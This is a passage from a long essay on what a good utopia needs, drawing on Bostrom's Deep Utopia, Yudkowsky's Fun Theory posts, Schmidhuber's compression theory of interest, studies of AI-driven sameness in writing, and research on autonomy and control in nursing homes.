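Norton and his colleagues also found that the effect disappeared when people failed to finish a task or had to take apart what they had built. A designer therefore has to decide how often people should fail. Guaranteeing success would remove the real chance of losing that Yudkowsky considers important, but if failure is possible, some people will work hard and have little to show for it. Failure in utopia could at least be less harmful than it is now, when someone whose business fails can lose her house.

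Most effort is also unpleasant while it lasts. A review by Louise David, Eliana Vassena and Erik Bijleveld (2024) combined 170 studies of mental effort, with 4,670 participants, and found that people generally felt more frustration and stress when tasks demanded more effort. Researchers or employers had set most of the tasks, so this doesn't contradict the research on flow. People can also dislike an hour of work and be glad of it afterwards. But the finding is a reason not to give people hard tasks on the assumption that they will enjoy them.

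Some early evidence suggests that easy help from AI with one activity can make the next one duller. Suqing Wu and colleagues (2025) ran four online experiments in which more than 3,500 people did tasks such as writing and brainstorming. People who used a chatbot for the first task generally did it better, but when they then did a different task alone, they were less interested and more bored than people who had worked alone both times. These effects appeared within a single session, so they may not last.

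### Bostrom's solved world

In *Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses a more extreme case, which he calls a post-instrumental condition, where no practical purpose requires human effort. According to Matthew Hammerton's review, also called *Deep Utopia* (Hammerton, 2024), Bostrom separates the loss of paid work from a deeper kind of redundancy. Bostrom considers the loss of work relatively superficial because schools and customs could prepare people for a life of art, sport, nature and conversation.

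More seriously, leisure would also lose much of its practical point. A man who exercises to stay healthy could have tiny machines condition his body while he slept. A woman studying Spanish could have a machine edit her brain to give her the language. Bostrom applies the same reasoning to parenting, since a machine might comfort a baby more reliably than an exhausted father and explain fractions more patiently.

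In each of these examples, one reason for doing something disappears, but people often have others. The man may like running, and the woman may enjoy puzzling out a poem. A child often wants her own father at the school play, not a better-behaved substitute. Teaching her fractions is a harder case, because if the machine teaches them better, a father who insists on doing it himself may be putting his own sense of purpose ahead of his daughter's education.

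Bostrom describes five layers of value that could remain. Most of the examples below come from Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander.

| Bostrom's layer | What remains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonic valence | Pleasure | Walking in the woods with the joy of a first child's birth |
| Experience texture | Experiences that are worth having for what they are about | Reading Shakespeare with a great critic's understanding |
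| Autotelic activity | Things people do for their own sake | Taking the dog for a walk |
| Artificial purpose | Goals people adopt in order to have something to strive for | Climbing Everest without mechanical help |
| Sociocultural entanglement | Purposes that depend on other people and on traditions | Honouring a grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her |

The layers are meant for people with increasingly strict demands. Someone satisfied with pleasure needs nothing more, while someone who wants to make a difference to others may not be content even with climbing Everest. Bostrom suggests, among other things, that Anna could arrange to be sad unless Ben climbs the mountain. This would give Ben a reason to climb, and Anna the purpose of providing it. Alexander finds this gimmicky and thinks a sporting contest that a whole community cares about would be a more natural version.

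The grandmother's wish is more convincing because she did not invent it to keep anyone busy. A machine could tend her grave perfectly, but she wanted her grandchildren to remember her, and only they can do that. As in golf, part of the goal is that a particular person achieves it. The same is often true of promises, apologies and friendships. People would therefore have some purposes that no machine could take over, though perhaps not enough to fill every day.

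### Criticisms of *Deep Utopia*

Hammerton compares Bostrom's view with the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces value. Bostrom accepts that by this standard life in a solved world would lack something important, but he suggests that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. Hammerton finds this plausible, but complains that Bostrom does not defend his theory of meaning against its rivals or explain how to weigh a loss of meaning against a gain in pleasure or beauty.

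Bostrom may also have conceded too much to Metz. If no one but her grandchildren can give the old woman what she wanted, they produce something of value that no machine could have produced without them. Metz could rightly answer that this is a small good compared with curing a disease, but most people today do not cure diseases either.

Alexander doubts that sport would survive. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody fully understands talent or training. If a computer could predict from a lifter's genes and training plan exactly how much she would lift in two years, the competition would test how faithfully each lifter followed her plan. If people had robot bodies, the best body would win, and arguments about unfair advantages would never end. He thinks worship could also become another routine duty, like filing taxes, if people found out which religion was true.

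His argument about sport is strongest for elite competition. Most people who enter a marathon already know they won't win, and many could predict their time to within a few minutes. They still want to find out whether they can do it, and even with an accurate forecast they would have to run the distance themselves. The forecast might make the race less exciting, but runners could agree not to look at it.

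The economist Robin Hanson, writing on Overcoming Bias, criticises the question itself because he thinks creatures like us are unlikely to stay rich, peaceful and in control for very long. He is more interested in what far more capable beings would do. He also thinks Bostrom's book describes the wants of people like Bostrom, left-leaning academics in rich Western countries, and has little to offer people who care about honour, conquest or having countless descendants.

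Bostrom partly answers the complaint that the solved world is unlikely. He compares it to a particle accelerator, which creates extreme conditions so that physicists can study what matter is made of. Imagining a world in which effort is useless can help people find out whether they value effort for itself, even if that world never exists. But the comparison does not answer Hanson's point about culture. A thought experiment that tests one group's values reveals little about everyone else's, and Hornsey and colleagues found in their surveys that even the amount of happiness people want differs between countries.

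### Pain, danger and what stories need

Alexander was most disappointed that Bostrom's book contains several short stories but none set in utopia. He thought a fair test of Bostrom's vision would be whether someone could tell a good story about people living there, and he wasn't sure he could write one himself.

Yudkowsky discussed this test in *Serious Stories* (2009). He once assumed that nobody could write stories about a world with a safe wish-granting machine, because the characters would wish their problems away. He later thought this should have warned him that he wouldn't want to live there. But he also noticed that good stories and good lives have different requirements. His childhood stories were bad because everything went well for his characters, and he improved only when he learned to hurt them. Real people, though, can go for years without a disaster and not feel that anything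 is missing.

He considers several reasons why readers might want characters to suffer. Perhaps a story needs only striving, and pain is an easy way to provide it. Perhaps happiness affects readers too little, because pleasure is so much weaker than pain. If either is right, a dull story about utopia may show only that such stories are hard to write. The test is more useful when the story fails because the characters have nothing to do.

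In the film *The Matrix* (1999), machines keep people in a simulated world. Agent Smith, one of the programs, says the first version was a perfect world without suffering, and that people rejected it and died in great numbers. He believes human beings define reality through misery and suffering, but he also mentions a theory that the machines lacked the programming language to describe a perfect world. In the sequel, *The Matrix Reloaded* (2003), another program says a second version, which included more of the horrors of history, also failed. Nearly everyone accepted a later version that gave them a choice, even though they were barely aware of having one.

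Viewers often remember only Smith's theory that people need misery. The film illustrates that a failed paradise may have several explanations, though it isn't evidence about what people would accept. A designer who accepted Smith's theory might add a great deal of misery when the real mistake was a poor design or a lack of choice.

Some evidence suggests that moderate hardship can be useful. Mark Seery, Alison Holman and Roxane Silver (2010) followed a national sample of 2,398 Americans for several years. People who had experienced some serious adversity, such as a bereavement or illness, were less distressed and more satisfied with their lives than people who had experienced either a lot of it or none. Nobody assigned these hardships at random, and people who report no adversity at all may be unusual in other ways. Even if a little adversity makes people resilient, they would need less resilience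 in a world with fewer disasters, and difficult but safe activities might also develop it.

Yudkowsky prefers to keep some pain. Under what he calls the path of courage, people would still have broken legs and broken hearts, but they would not suffer anything that destroys a mind, such as torture or years of exhausting misery. They would also become stronger, so the remaining pain would frighten them less. He contrasts this with Pearce's plan to abolish suffering completely, which he thinks is probably feasible. He admits that he may favour his own plan only because it is the smaller change. A child who grew up in the world he prefers might see heartbreak as we see smallpox, and want to abolish it too.

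It is easier to make danger optional than grief. Alexander especially liked Bostrom's brief suggestion of utopia-free zones, where no machine would come to the rescue. A climber who thinks Everest means nothing without a risk of death could go there. But suppose she falls into a crevasse, changes her mind and calls for help. If the machines save her, the danger was never quite real, and if they don't, they let her die while she begs to live. A safe word would help, although some climbers would want to go without one. The climber also imposes her risk on her children and friends, who may not care how meaningful she finds the climb.

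### When nobody needs rescue

Many people find purpose in helping others, so a world with no victims to help could be a loss for them. In *Higher Purpose*, Yudkowsky (2009) accepts that people with a purpose in life tend to report being happier, but he dislikes the advice that unhappy people should choose a cause to improve their own lives. Someone who does this is still thinking about herself, and may avoid asking whether her work does any good because the answer could spoil her satisfaction. He thinks people acquire a real purpose by noticing something outside themselves that they care about.

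Nobody should preserve suffering to keep altruists busy. Yudkowsky would want a superintelligence to fix every problem where solving it quickly matters more than having humans solve it. He considers the unhappiness of an altruist with nobody to save small compared with that of a mother watching her child die. An altruist who cared about the child would presumably agree.

She would also still have people and things to care about. Yudkowsky mentions friends, family, truth, art and freedom. The problems that would disappear are those so urgent that it makes no difference whether a person or a machine solves them. One of his readers realised that she enjoyed serving others and that they did not have to be in danger for her to help them. She could entertain them instead, even if she only sang something simple and gave one person a moment's pleasure.

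A machine could sing better than a human singer. If her listener only wants to hear beautiful music, he may prefer the machine, and she will have to find someone who cares that she is the one singing. That could be painful for people who are used to being needed by strangers, such as doctors, who can help patients whatever those patients think of them.

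## Novelty, growth and the avoidance of sameness

People with a purpose can still run out of new things to do, especially if they live for thousands of years. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), a man called Peer lives as software and never has to die. He runs a program on himself that changes his passions at random. He has spent sixty-seven years studying the brain, written more than three hundred comic operas and made discoveries in group theory, a branch of mathematics. In one scene, the program has given him a passion for carving table legs. He has 162,329 of them and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000.

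In *Complex Novelty* (2008), Yudkowsky calls this passage horrifying and objects that carving another table leg teaches Peer nothing new. One reader answered that Peer might still have harder things to do, since the program picks his hobbies. Another defended the simple pleasure of making things, and thought Yudkowsky should want to carve at least four legs, enough for a table. Both points about Peer are fair, but neither settles whether someone who lived long enough would run out of interesting things.

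### Faster learners and harder problems

Yudkowsky's main example is the Rubik's Cube. Someone who has never seen one learns several deep ideas while solving it, including parity, which explains why some arrangements are impossible, and the "macro", a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest almost unchanged. The second scrambled cube may still be difficult, but it has less to teach. Learning is fun but uses up fun, and a mind that generalises well uses it up faster because it needs fewer examples to see what they have in common.

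This seems to imply that Peer should make himself stupid enough to find every table leg a fresh challenge. Yudkowsky rejects the idea because a chimpanzee can spend a lifetime on tasks that would bore a person, but it cannot understand a Rubik's Cube at all. The interesting problems for any mind lie between the trivial and the impossible. As the mind learns, some problems become too easy, and others go from impossible to very hard. For example, someone who has solved the cube will find it easier to invent group theory.

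Whether a growing mind runs out of new things to learn depends on how fast its supply of lessons grows compared with how fast it learns. Suppose a mind at level 10 learns 10 lessons a year and a mind at level 100 learns 100. A world with only 100 lessons lasts the first mind ten years and the second one year. If the number of lessons a mind can learn is instead the square of its level, the first mind still has 100 lessons, which last ten years, but the second has 10,000, which last a century. Yudkowsky thinks that even this kind of growth would give people more fun than they could use before they outgrew it, but he gives no estimate of how quickly learning speeds up. If the second mind learned 10,000 lessons a year, it would still run out in a year.

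Someone who kept learning without getting smarter would eventually have more memories and skills than she could connect. Yudkowsky therefore suspects that intelligence should grow at least fast enough for people to absorb what they have learned. *31 Laws of Fun* adds that people should not get smarter faster than they can integrate their new intelligence. Making a keen chess player a thousand times smarter overnight would open up much harder games to her, but it would also spoil chess before she had explored it and probably leave her with little to talk about with the rest of her chess club.

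Neither limit is quantified. Even at a good pace, people would have to leave each level of intelligence after exploring only a tiny part of what it offered. Yudkowsky, who likes to kill every monster in a computer game before moving on, thinks leaving so much unexplored is as much tragedy as a better world could need.

Yudkowsky also considers whether the supply of deep ideas could run out, leaving people only trivial things to learn, such as that 845 times 109 is 92,105. His best evidence against this is a mathematical puzzle called the Busy Beaver problem. The puzzle is to find the largest number of steps a simple computing machine of a given size can run before it stops, leaving aside machines that never stop. For machines with one to four internal states, the answers are 1, 6, 21 and 107. When Yudkowsky wrote, mathematicians believed but had not proved that the answer for five states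 was 47,176,870, and an online group proved it in 2024. No single method can solve the puzzle for every size, so larger machines must keep requiring new ideas. Yudkowsky calls this suggestive but not conclusive. The argument also doesn't show that the new ideas would interest anyone, and he expects some readers to feel that an eternity of studying slightly larger machines would be no adventure.

### Fun as compression

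The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has a formal theory of why things start and stop being interesting. It builds on data compression, which lets a computer store a file in fewer bits by describing its patterns instead of every detail. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) imagines an agent that stores everything it observes and keeps looking for shorter ways to describe it. Whenever the agent finds one, it gets a reward proportional to the number of bits saved. It then chooses actions that it expects to lead to more savings.

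| What the agent observes | Bits needed before | Bits needed after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tune in which it has just noticed a pattern | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| The same tune once it has nothing more to learn from it | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| Random noise | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| A dark room | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Schmidhuber calls data more beautiful to an observer the fewer bits she needs to encode it, and defines its interestingness as the rate at which that beauty increases. Newton's law of gravity was a great discovery by this standard because one short rule shortened the description of countless falling objects. Schmidhuber argues that random noise is as boring as darkness, since the observer cannot learn to describe it more briefly. Older measures of information treat noise as full of surprises because nobody can predict what comes next.

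The theory also makes Yudkowsky's argument about the cube more precise. The total reward from a record is the difference between its original length and the shortest description the observer can find. If a novice can shorten a 1,000-bit record to 900 bits and an expert can shorten it to 600, the expert gets four times the reward, though she may exhaust it quickly. Peer gets almost no reward from his 162,329th table leg. One of Yudkowsky's readers imagined an exception in which Peer finds something crawling in leg 89,402 and has to revise his theory of table legs.

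Schmidhuber sets aside pleasures that don't come from learning, such as a hot bath on a cold day or a song that reminds someone of a first kiss. He presents curiosity as a drive that helps an agent achieve its other goals, and doesn't claim it is all anyone wants. A designer who used his formula to measure how good a life was would make a serious mistake, because the formula counts a hundred bits the same whether they come from a wallpaper pattern or a letter from one's son.

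### Being told the answer

The formula treats working something out and being told it as the same if both save the same number of bits, but most people feel a difference. In *Joy in Discovery* (2008), Yudkowsky repeats a story about one of the first physicists to realise that stars burn by fusion. When his girlfriend said how beautiful the stars were, he replied that he was the only man in the world who knew why they shone.

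Yudkowsky considers several reasons why being the first to discover something might feel so good. The discoverer has struggled with the problem for months, so the answer makes sense of many puzzling details at once, and she understands it more deeply than if she had looked it up. She may also value the answer more because it took so much effort. The least flattering possibility is that she enjoys having beaten everyone else. If that is the main reason, each truth can give this pleasure to only one person. Newton would then have used up much of the pleasure available in physics, and a superintelligence might quickly use up the rest.

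Yudkowsky replies that if the universe is large enough, someone far away has already found every answer we are looking for, and this spoils nothing for us. He concludes that anything you don't understand is still a mystery to you, even if your neighbour understands it. One reader made the good objection that the neighbour can tell you the answer. Another no longer enjoyed adventure games because the solutions are now online. He used to spend weeks on a puzzle, but now he looks up the answer as soon as he gets frustrated and loses the pleasure of finally solving it. Others admitted that status drove them and doubted that they could choose a different motive.

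*31 Laws of Fun* says that telling people truths they haven't worked out does not always help them. A superintelligence could act on this by waiting until someone asked and then offering a hint before the solution, except when the answer was as urgent as a cure for cancer. Hints would help people who enjoy the puzzle, but not the physicist under the stars, who wanted to be the only one who knew.

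One reader of *Complex Novelty* predicted that if people could copy an insight directly from one brain to another, learning it slowly would seem like pretending. Only insights that nobody had reached before would then be satisfying, and the reader doubted that nature contains enough unsolved problems for everyone.

### Whether an endless life must become tedious

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that even an unlimited supply of new things would not keep an endless life from becoming boring. His essay "The Makropulos Case" (1973) takes its title from a play by Karel Čapek. The play's heroine, Elina Makropulos, is 342 years old because an elixir of life has kept her at 42 for three centuries. She has become bored, cold and indifferent to everything. She refuses another dose and dies.

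Williams argued that people have good reason to avoid death while they have what he called categorical desires, which are desires that give someone a reason to stay alive, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up. A preference for good food over bad, for as long as one is alive, gives no such reason.

He then argued that if Elina's character stays the same, everything that could happen to her and matter to someone with that character will eventually have happened. If her character changes enough to keep life interesting, the later woman may share none of her present aims, and Elina would then have no reason to look forward to that woman's life as her own.

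John Martin Fischer replied in "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994). He accepted that some pleasures exhaust themselves. A man who climbs a mountain only to prove he can has no reason to climb it again. But people keep enjoying music, good meals, sex and prayer throughout their lives, as long as they space them out and do other things too. Fischer also pointed out that people's characters change a great deal over an ordinary life. We don't usually conclude that someone else has taken their place, provided that they changed gradually and for reasons they accept.

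Fischer's examples come from lives of normal length. If a woman still loves a quartet she has heard every winter for fifty years, that is little evidence that she would love it in her ten-thousandth winter, and research on fading pleasure covers decades at most. But Williams had the harder task, because he needed to show that every endless life would become tedious. Elina is poor evidence for that claim. She has kept her age secret, changed her name repeatedly and outlived people she loved, so loneliness could explain her coldness just as well as boredom.

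Yudkowsky's hopes for growing minds depend on Fischer being right about change. Someone who gets steadily cleverer for ten thousand years may end up with none of her original interests. A proposal in Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) might hold such a life together: people should seek novelty at a middle level of activity, and never tire of the most basic processes, such as breathing, or the most general ones, such as caring about other minds. A woman could then love her brother for a thousand years while constantly finding new things to do with him, so at least one of her reasons for living would last even as her hobbies changed completely.

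Even if Williams was right, his argument would not justify limiting anyone's life to eighty years. Elina lived for three centuries and could choose to stop living when she had had enough. A designer that made everyone immortal would need to give them the same choice.

### Repeating the best moment

A designer trying to make people happy might make them unable to feel boredom, because it is unpleasant, or might not consider boredom at all. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines a mind with almost every human value except the dislike of repetition. He thinks it would find one highly optimised experience and replay it forever.

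His reasoning comes from a standard problem in artificial intelligence, the choice between exploring new options and exploiting the best one found so far. Suppose a machine plans 10,000 days for someone and scores each day from 0 to 10. It tries 200 kinds of day and finds that the best scores 9.8. Another experiment could raise the score by at most 0.2 a day, and most would lower it. The machine therefore repeats the best day for the remaining 9,800 days, which is correct by its own standard. It would behave differently only if a day's score fell with each repetition, or if the designer had included variety in the scoring in some other way.

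Some critics replied that any capable machine needs something like boredom, because an agent that keeps repeating itself will never make progress in science or engineering. That is true of the machine's own research, but it could keep inventing better power stations for a million years while the people it looked after lived the same day over and over.

These people might not feel bored, because the machine could erase their memories each night or make every repetition feel new. Yudkowsky describes a similar case, in which a mind feels that its experiences are incredibly novel when they aren't. So the objection to the repeated day must rest on the judgement that a life with only one day in it lacks most of what makes a life worth having, however good the day is. Someone who cares only about pleasure will disagree, and the essay is unlikely to change his mind. Yudkowsky thinks evolution happened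 to give us this form of boredom, and he doesn't claim that every intelligent being would value variety. He thinks a machine will not protect variety unless someone gives it a reason to.

### Similar lives and similar text

A milder mistake would be to give everyone a varied life but make all the lives much the same. Suppose a superintelligence advises a million people on how to spend a free year. It predicts that each would rate a year of pottery at 8.1 and their second choice, which might be sailing, beekeeping or learning Welsh, at 8.0. If it always recommends the best option, everyone will take up pottery. Each person gains a tenth of a point, but none can hear from a neighbour what beekeeping is like, and if the prediction was wrong, it was wrong for everybody. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a society needs different "experiments of living" for much the same reason.

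In an early experiment on whether AI makes people's writing more alike, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories. Some wrote unaided, some could get one idea from a language model, and some could get up to five. About 600 other people rated the stories written with up to five AI ideas about 8% more novel than the unaided ones, and the less creative writers benefited most. But the stories written with AI ideas were also more similar to each other than the unaided ones were.

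In a later study, *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers to each from every model they tested. They tested more than 70 models and described 25 in detail. They compared answers using software that scores pairs of texts near 1 if their meanings are closely related and near 0 if they are unrelated. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success and wealth. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river.

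Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, accept that the answers cluster but think these scores exaggerate how much. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and many words even when their ideas differ. The researchers therefore measured how similar answers were when they expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

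| Pairs of answers | Share with similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| To different requests | About 0.05% |
| To the same request, with different ideas (sorted by a language model) | 20% |
| To the same request, with different ideas (sorted by a clustering program) | 32% |
| To the same request, whatever the ideas (Jiang and colleagues) | 61.2% |

The last figure comes from a setting meant to make answers more varied. It is still two to three times as high as the figures for different ideas, so some of the sameness remains after this correction. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models, and found rivers in 80.5% of them. But time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity. Nobody knows whether people would give more varied answers to the same requests. The researchers ran a small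 pilot to find out, but didn't use the answers because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

Changing the request helped somewhat. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the classifiable answers. The effective number of different ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

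Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people rate each of 750 answers, and found that people often disagreed about which were good. The automatic scoring systems that developers use to train models matched the average human rating less closely when people disagreed, or when they liked several answers about equally. Such a system may score one answer clearly higher than another that people like just as much, and a model trained on those scores will learn to prefer the higher-scoring one. The superintelligence in the pottery example did something similar when it treated a difference of a tenth of a point as decisive.

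None of these experiments shows that people's lives are becoming more alike. Doshi and Hauser studied what people wrote in one sitting, and the other researchers studied only what models wrote. People who receive almost the same advice about how to spend a free year could still do very different things. A model could also recommend pottery to everyone but word it differently each time, and software that compares texts might rate its advice as varied. To measure the effect on lives, researchers would have to assign people at random to use one model, several models or none for some years, and then compare their jobs, friends, homes and hobbies.

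If lives were converging, a designer could leave room for many different communities. It could also tell people when their best options are nearly equally good, instead of recommending only one. Some of the million people would still choose pottery, but the others would have a reason to try beekeeping.

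## Help that takes away control over one's own life

If a superintelligence advises someone to take up pottery, she can still ignore the advice. But if it also ensures that her year turns out equally well whatever she does, she loses autonomy, which means directing one's own life through one's own choices and having those choices make a difference.

Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* (2009) describes two ways help can damage autonomy. Help can be so strong that a person's choices no longer affect her results, or she can believe it to be so reliable that she stops trying. Human helpers seldom do the first kind of damage, because they can't foresee or control enough of anyone's life. The second kind is more familiar. Yudkowsky mentions a child whose parents give her a hundred-million-dollar trust fund, which leaves her little reason to do the many things she still could.

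### How much still depends on the person

Yudkowsky imagines a machine designed to ensure that a woman ends up with at least a million dollars. It forecasts that she will earn $999,750 if left alone, so it gives her $250 and leaves. By one measure, she made 99.975% of the money herself. But if she had decided to do nothing, the machine would have forecast that too and given her the whole million. Yudkowsky compares it with a machine that gives her a million dollars regardless of what she would earn. The second machine gives her four thousand times as much, yet he thinks it interferes with her life less, because every dollar she earns still adds to her total.

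The table adds two more machines to his example. One makes up half of any shortfall below $1 million, and the other only guarantees her $20,000.

| What the machine does | Total if she works | Total if she does nothing | Difference her work makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $999,750 | $0 | $999,750 |
| Tops her up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Makes up half of any shortfall | $999,875 | $500,000 | $499,875 |
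| Tops her up to $20,000 | $999,750 | $20,000 | $979,750 |
| Gives her $1,000,000 regardless | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |

A person can therefore receive guarantees and large gifts and still control her own life. A safety net well below what she would reach anyway leaves almost everything up to her. She loses control when the machine has a target for her and adjusts its help so that she reaches it whatever she does.

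Yudkowsky raises an awkward objection to his own view, which makes the value of a gift depend on how the machine decided to give it. A machine trying to help could reasonably complain that the same $250 is welcome from one helper and unwelcome from another. He replies that people sometimes care only about the result, as with a cure for cancer, and sometimes also about how they got there. One reader suggested saying more simply that she cares what the machine would have done if she had worked more or less. The table makes that comparison, which doesn't require looking inside the machine.

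Another reader pointed out that the woman with the guaranteed million still decides whether to spend years building a business or lying on a sofa. That is a fair point if the machine guarantees only money. She would have less left to decide if it also topped up her skills, her reputation and her friends' opinion of her.

### Help that people come to rely on

Some evidence supports the trust-fund worry. The economists Douglas Holtz-Eakin, David Joulfaian and Harvey Rosen (1993) used American tax records to compare people who had inherited different amounts. A single person who inherited about $150,000 was roughly four times as likely to leave the workforce as one who inherited less than $25,000. But some of these people may have left to do something they cared about more, rather than because they had given up. The Swedish lottery winners cut their working hours only a little.

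A designer might keep people trying by pretending that it won't rescue them, then rescuing them anyway. Yudkowsky doubts that this would work for long. He cites Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, who ran the American central bank while financiers came to expect it to bail them out. A superintelligence could lie more convincingly, but he still rejects the idea because people can want to actually steer their own lives, rather than falsely believe that they do.

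In Robert Sheckley's comic story "Street of Dreams, Feet of Clay" (1968), the help is honest. Carmody moves to Bellwether, a model city that can think and talk. It is clean, beautiful and anxious to please, and he is its only resident. The city feeds him and then worries that he hasn't eaten enough. Wherever he walks, it keeps giving him its opinions about his habits, like a fond mother, and he eventually leaves.

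Bellwether doesn't lock Carmody in or make his decisions, so by the test in the table he has kept his control. He has no part of the day, though, when he can make a small bad decision without discussing it. Teaching the city to be quiet would easily fix that, but if it went on watching and adjusting things, it would bring back the woman's problem with the million dollars, and Carmody might not even know he had it.

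### Rules that are the same for everyone

Yudkowsky found his remedy in the law. As a boy at an Orthodox Jewish school, he had resented the idea that medieval rabbis must be wiser than modern ones, and he assumed that courts follow precedent out of the same respect for the past. He later learned that precedent also helps people predict the legal consequences of their actions and plan accordingly, because courts decide similar cases the same way. On this view, a judge's job is to keep people's surroundings predictable while they pursue their own aims, rather than to produce the best result in each case, as an engineer might.

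He suggests that a superintelligence could help people in a similar way, by giving them a world with better rules and then leaving them alone. The rules would have to be stable and simple enough for people to use. Gravity has no exceptions, so people studied it and learned to fly instead of praying for exceptions. If something like a god granted them, people would spend their time asking for them. One reader made the same point about unemployment benefit, and preferred a fixed sum for a fixed number of weeks to an official who decides what would be good for him.

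Present law does badly by this standard, as Yudkowsky admits, since nobody can know all the regulations. Another reader doubted that better rules would be simple, since a rule against accidental death, for example, needs something intelligent to decide what counts as an accident. The reply was that judges also reason in complicated ways, but people can predict them fairly well because people reason in similar ways. This reply works for ordinary accidents, but less well for a man who walks along a cliff edge half hoping to fall.

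The hardest test comes when the rules let someone come to serious harm. Suppose that in the new world broken bones mend overnight but a damaged spinal cord never heals, and everyone knows it. Marek, who is nineteen and slightly drunk, dives into a lake that is shallow after a dry summer. The designer can see that he will hit the bottom. If it does nothing, he will never walk again, but if it raises the water, his friends will learn that divers are protected and will stop checking the depth.

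Most people would want the designer to raise the water, and a rule that forbids it looks heartless. But the designer could have prevented the dilemma by setting the rules at the start so that spinal cords also heal, over perhaps a year. Marek would then spend a miserable year recovering from his mistake and would probably check the depth next time. This fits Yudkowsky's own view that mistakes should have proportionate penalties. The designer can also announce exceptions in advance, such as rescue for anyone under sixteen, without making the rules less predictable.

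This approach works best for injuries to the body. It doesn't help a father who neglects his children for twenty years and loses them, because only a rule that alters the children's minds would mend the damage. The same rules can also affect people very differently. A swimmer with epilepsy is much more likely than other swimmers to drown in the same lake.

A superintelligence might also be able to predict what each set of rules would do to Marek before choosing one. If it chose the rules to give him a particular life, he would be no freer than the woman with the guaranteed million. *31 Laws of Fun* recommends choosing good rules at the start instead of putting pressure on individual lives, but the two differ only if the designer compares the rules by their general effects. That is probably good enough for one person among billions.

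### Living by one's own strength

Predictable rules are of little use to people who can't do anything for themselves. *Seq Rerun Living By Your Own Strength*, a summary of a December 2008 post by Yudkowsky, contrasts hunter-gatherers, who strung their own bows, wove their own baskets and whittled their own flutes, with modern people, who depend on tools they don't understand and couldn't make. Civilisation needs specialists to keep everyone alive efficiently, but a society with a surplus could use some of it to let people acquire new abilities of their own.

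Readers of the summary objected that hunter-gatherers also divided their work, so none of them really lived by their own strength, and that most people would rather buy a tool from someone who makes it well and get on with their lives. They are right that self-sufficiency is a poor ideal. Being unable to make a violin doesn't alienate a violinist from anything. But she has reason to worry if the violin corrects her mistakes without her knowledge, because she can no longer find out how well she plays.

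### Plants, films and visitors

The psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin (1976) tested the effects of control on people who had lost much of it, 91 residents on two floors of a Connecticut nursing home. They chose at random which floor would get which treatment. On one floor, the administrator gave a talk that stressed the residents' responsibility for themselves, including how they arranged their rooms and spent their time. He let them pick a plant to look after and choose which night to see a film. On the other floor, he stressed the staff's responsibility for making residents happy. Those residents got a plant that the nurses watered, and he told them which night they would see the film.

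Three weeks later, the residents of the first floor said they were happier and more active. Combined ratings from interviews and nurses suggested that 93% of them had improved, compared with 21% on the other floor. Ten people from the first floor and one from the second entered a contest to guess the number of jelly beans in a jar.

Rodin and Langer (1977) followed up eighteen months later. Seven of the 47 people in the responsibility group had died (15%), compared with 13 of the 44 others (30%). The study became famous for this difference, but the researchers had miscalculated the statistics and published a correction in 1978. A difference this large would arise by chance nearly one time in ten.

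A bigger weakness is that the researchers assigned whole floors, so they were effectively comparing two floors, however many people lived there. A popular nurse or a bad winter on one of them could account for the difference. The first floor's residents also got several things at once, so we can't tell whether the talk, the plant or the film mattered. Much of the talk was about freedoms that both groups already had, so the residents may have benefited mostly from hearing that they were still in charge of their lives.

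Richard Schulz's (1976) experiment is stronger in this respect because he assigned individuals at random, but it had only 40 participants in four groups. College students visited people in a retirement home for about two months. One group decided when the visits happened and how long they lasted. A second group got visits on the same pattern and knew in advance when they would happen. A third got visits without warning, and a fourth got none.

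The first two groups ended up healthier, more active and more hopeful than the other two. People who could only predict the visits did about as well as people who controlled them, with no reliable difference between the two groups. With ten people in each group, Schulz could easily have missed a modest benefit of control. Still, his result fits Yudkowsky's emphasis on predictable rules better than it fits the claim that people must decide everything themselves.

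After the visits stopped, Schulz and Barbara Hanusa (1978) followed the residents for up to three and a half years. The two groups that had done well declined sharply in health and zest for life, while the other two stayed much as they were. Schulz and Hanusa suggested that residents in Langer and Rodin's study had learned to see control as their own, whereas residents in Schulz's study had depended on a student who left. This is plausible, but the end of the visits may also have been hardest on residents who had come to look forward to them. Either way, giving people control as a trial and then withdrawing it may leave them worse off than never offering it, so a designer can't assume that temporary experiments are harmless.

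### Whether everyone needs autonomy

Findings from nursing home residents in Connecticut may not apply to everyone. But self-determination theory, which the American psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed over several decades, holds that people everywhere have three basic psychological needs. They need to feel effective (competence), to feel close to others (relatedness), and to act willingly, for reasons they endorse (autonomy). A daughter who follows her parents' advice because she trusts them is autonomous in this sense, but she may not be if she rebels only because her friends expect it.

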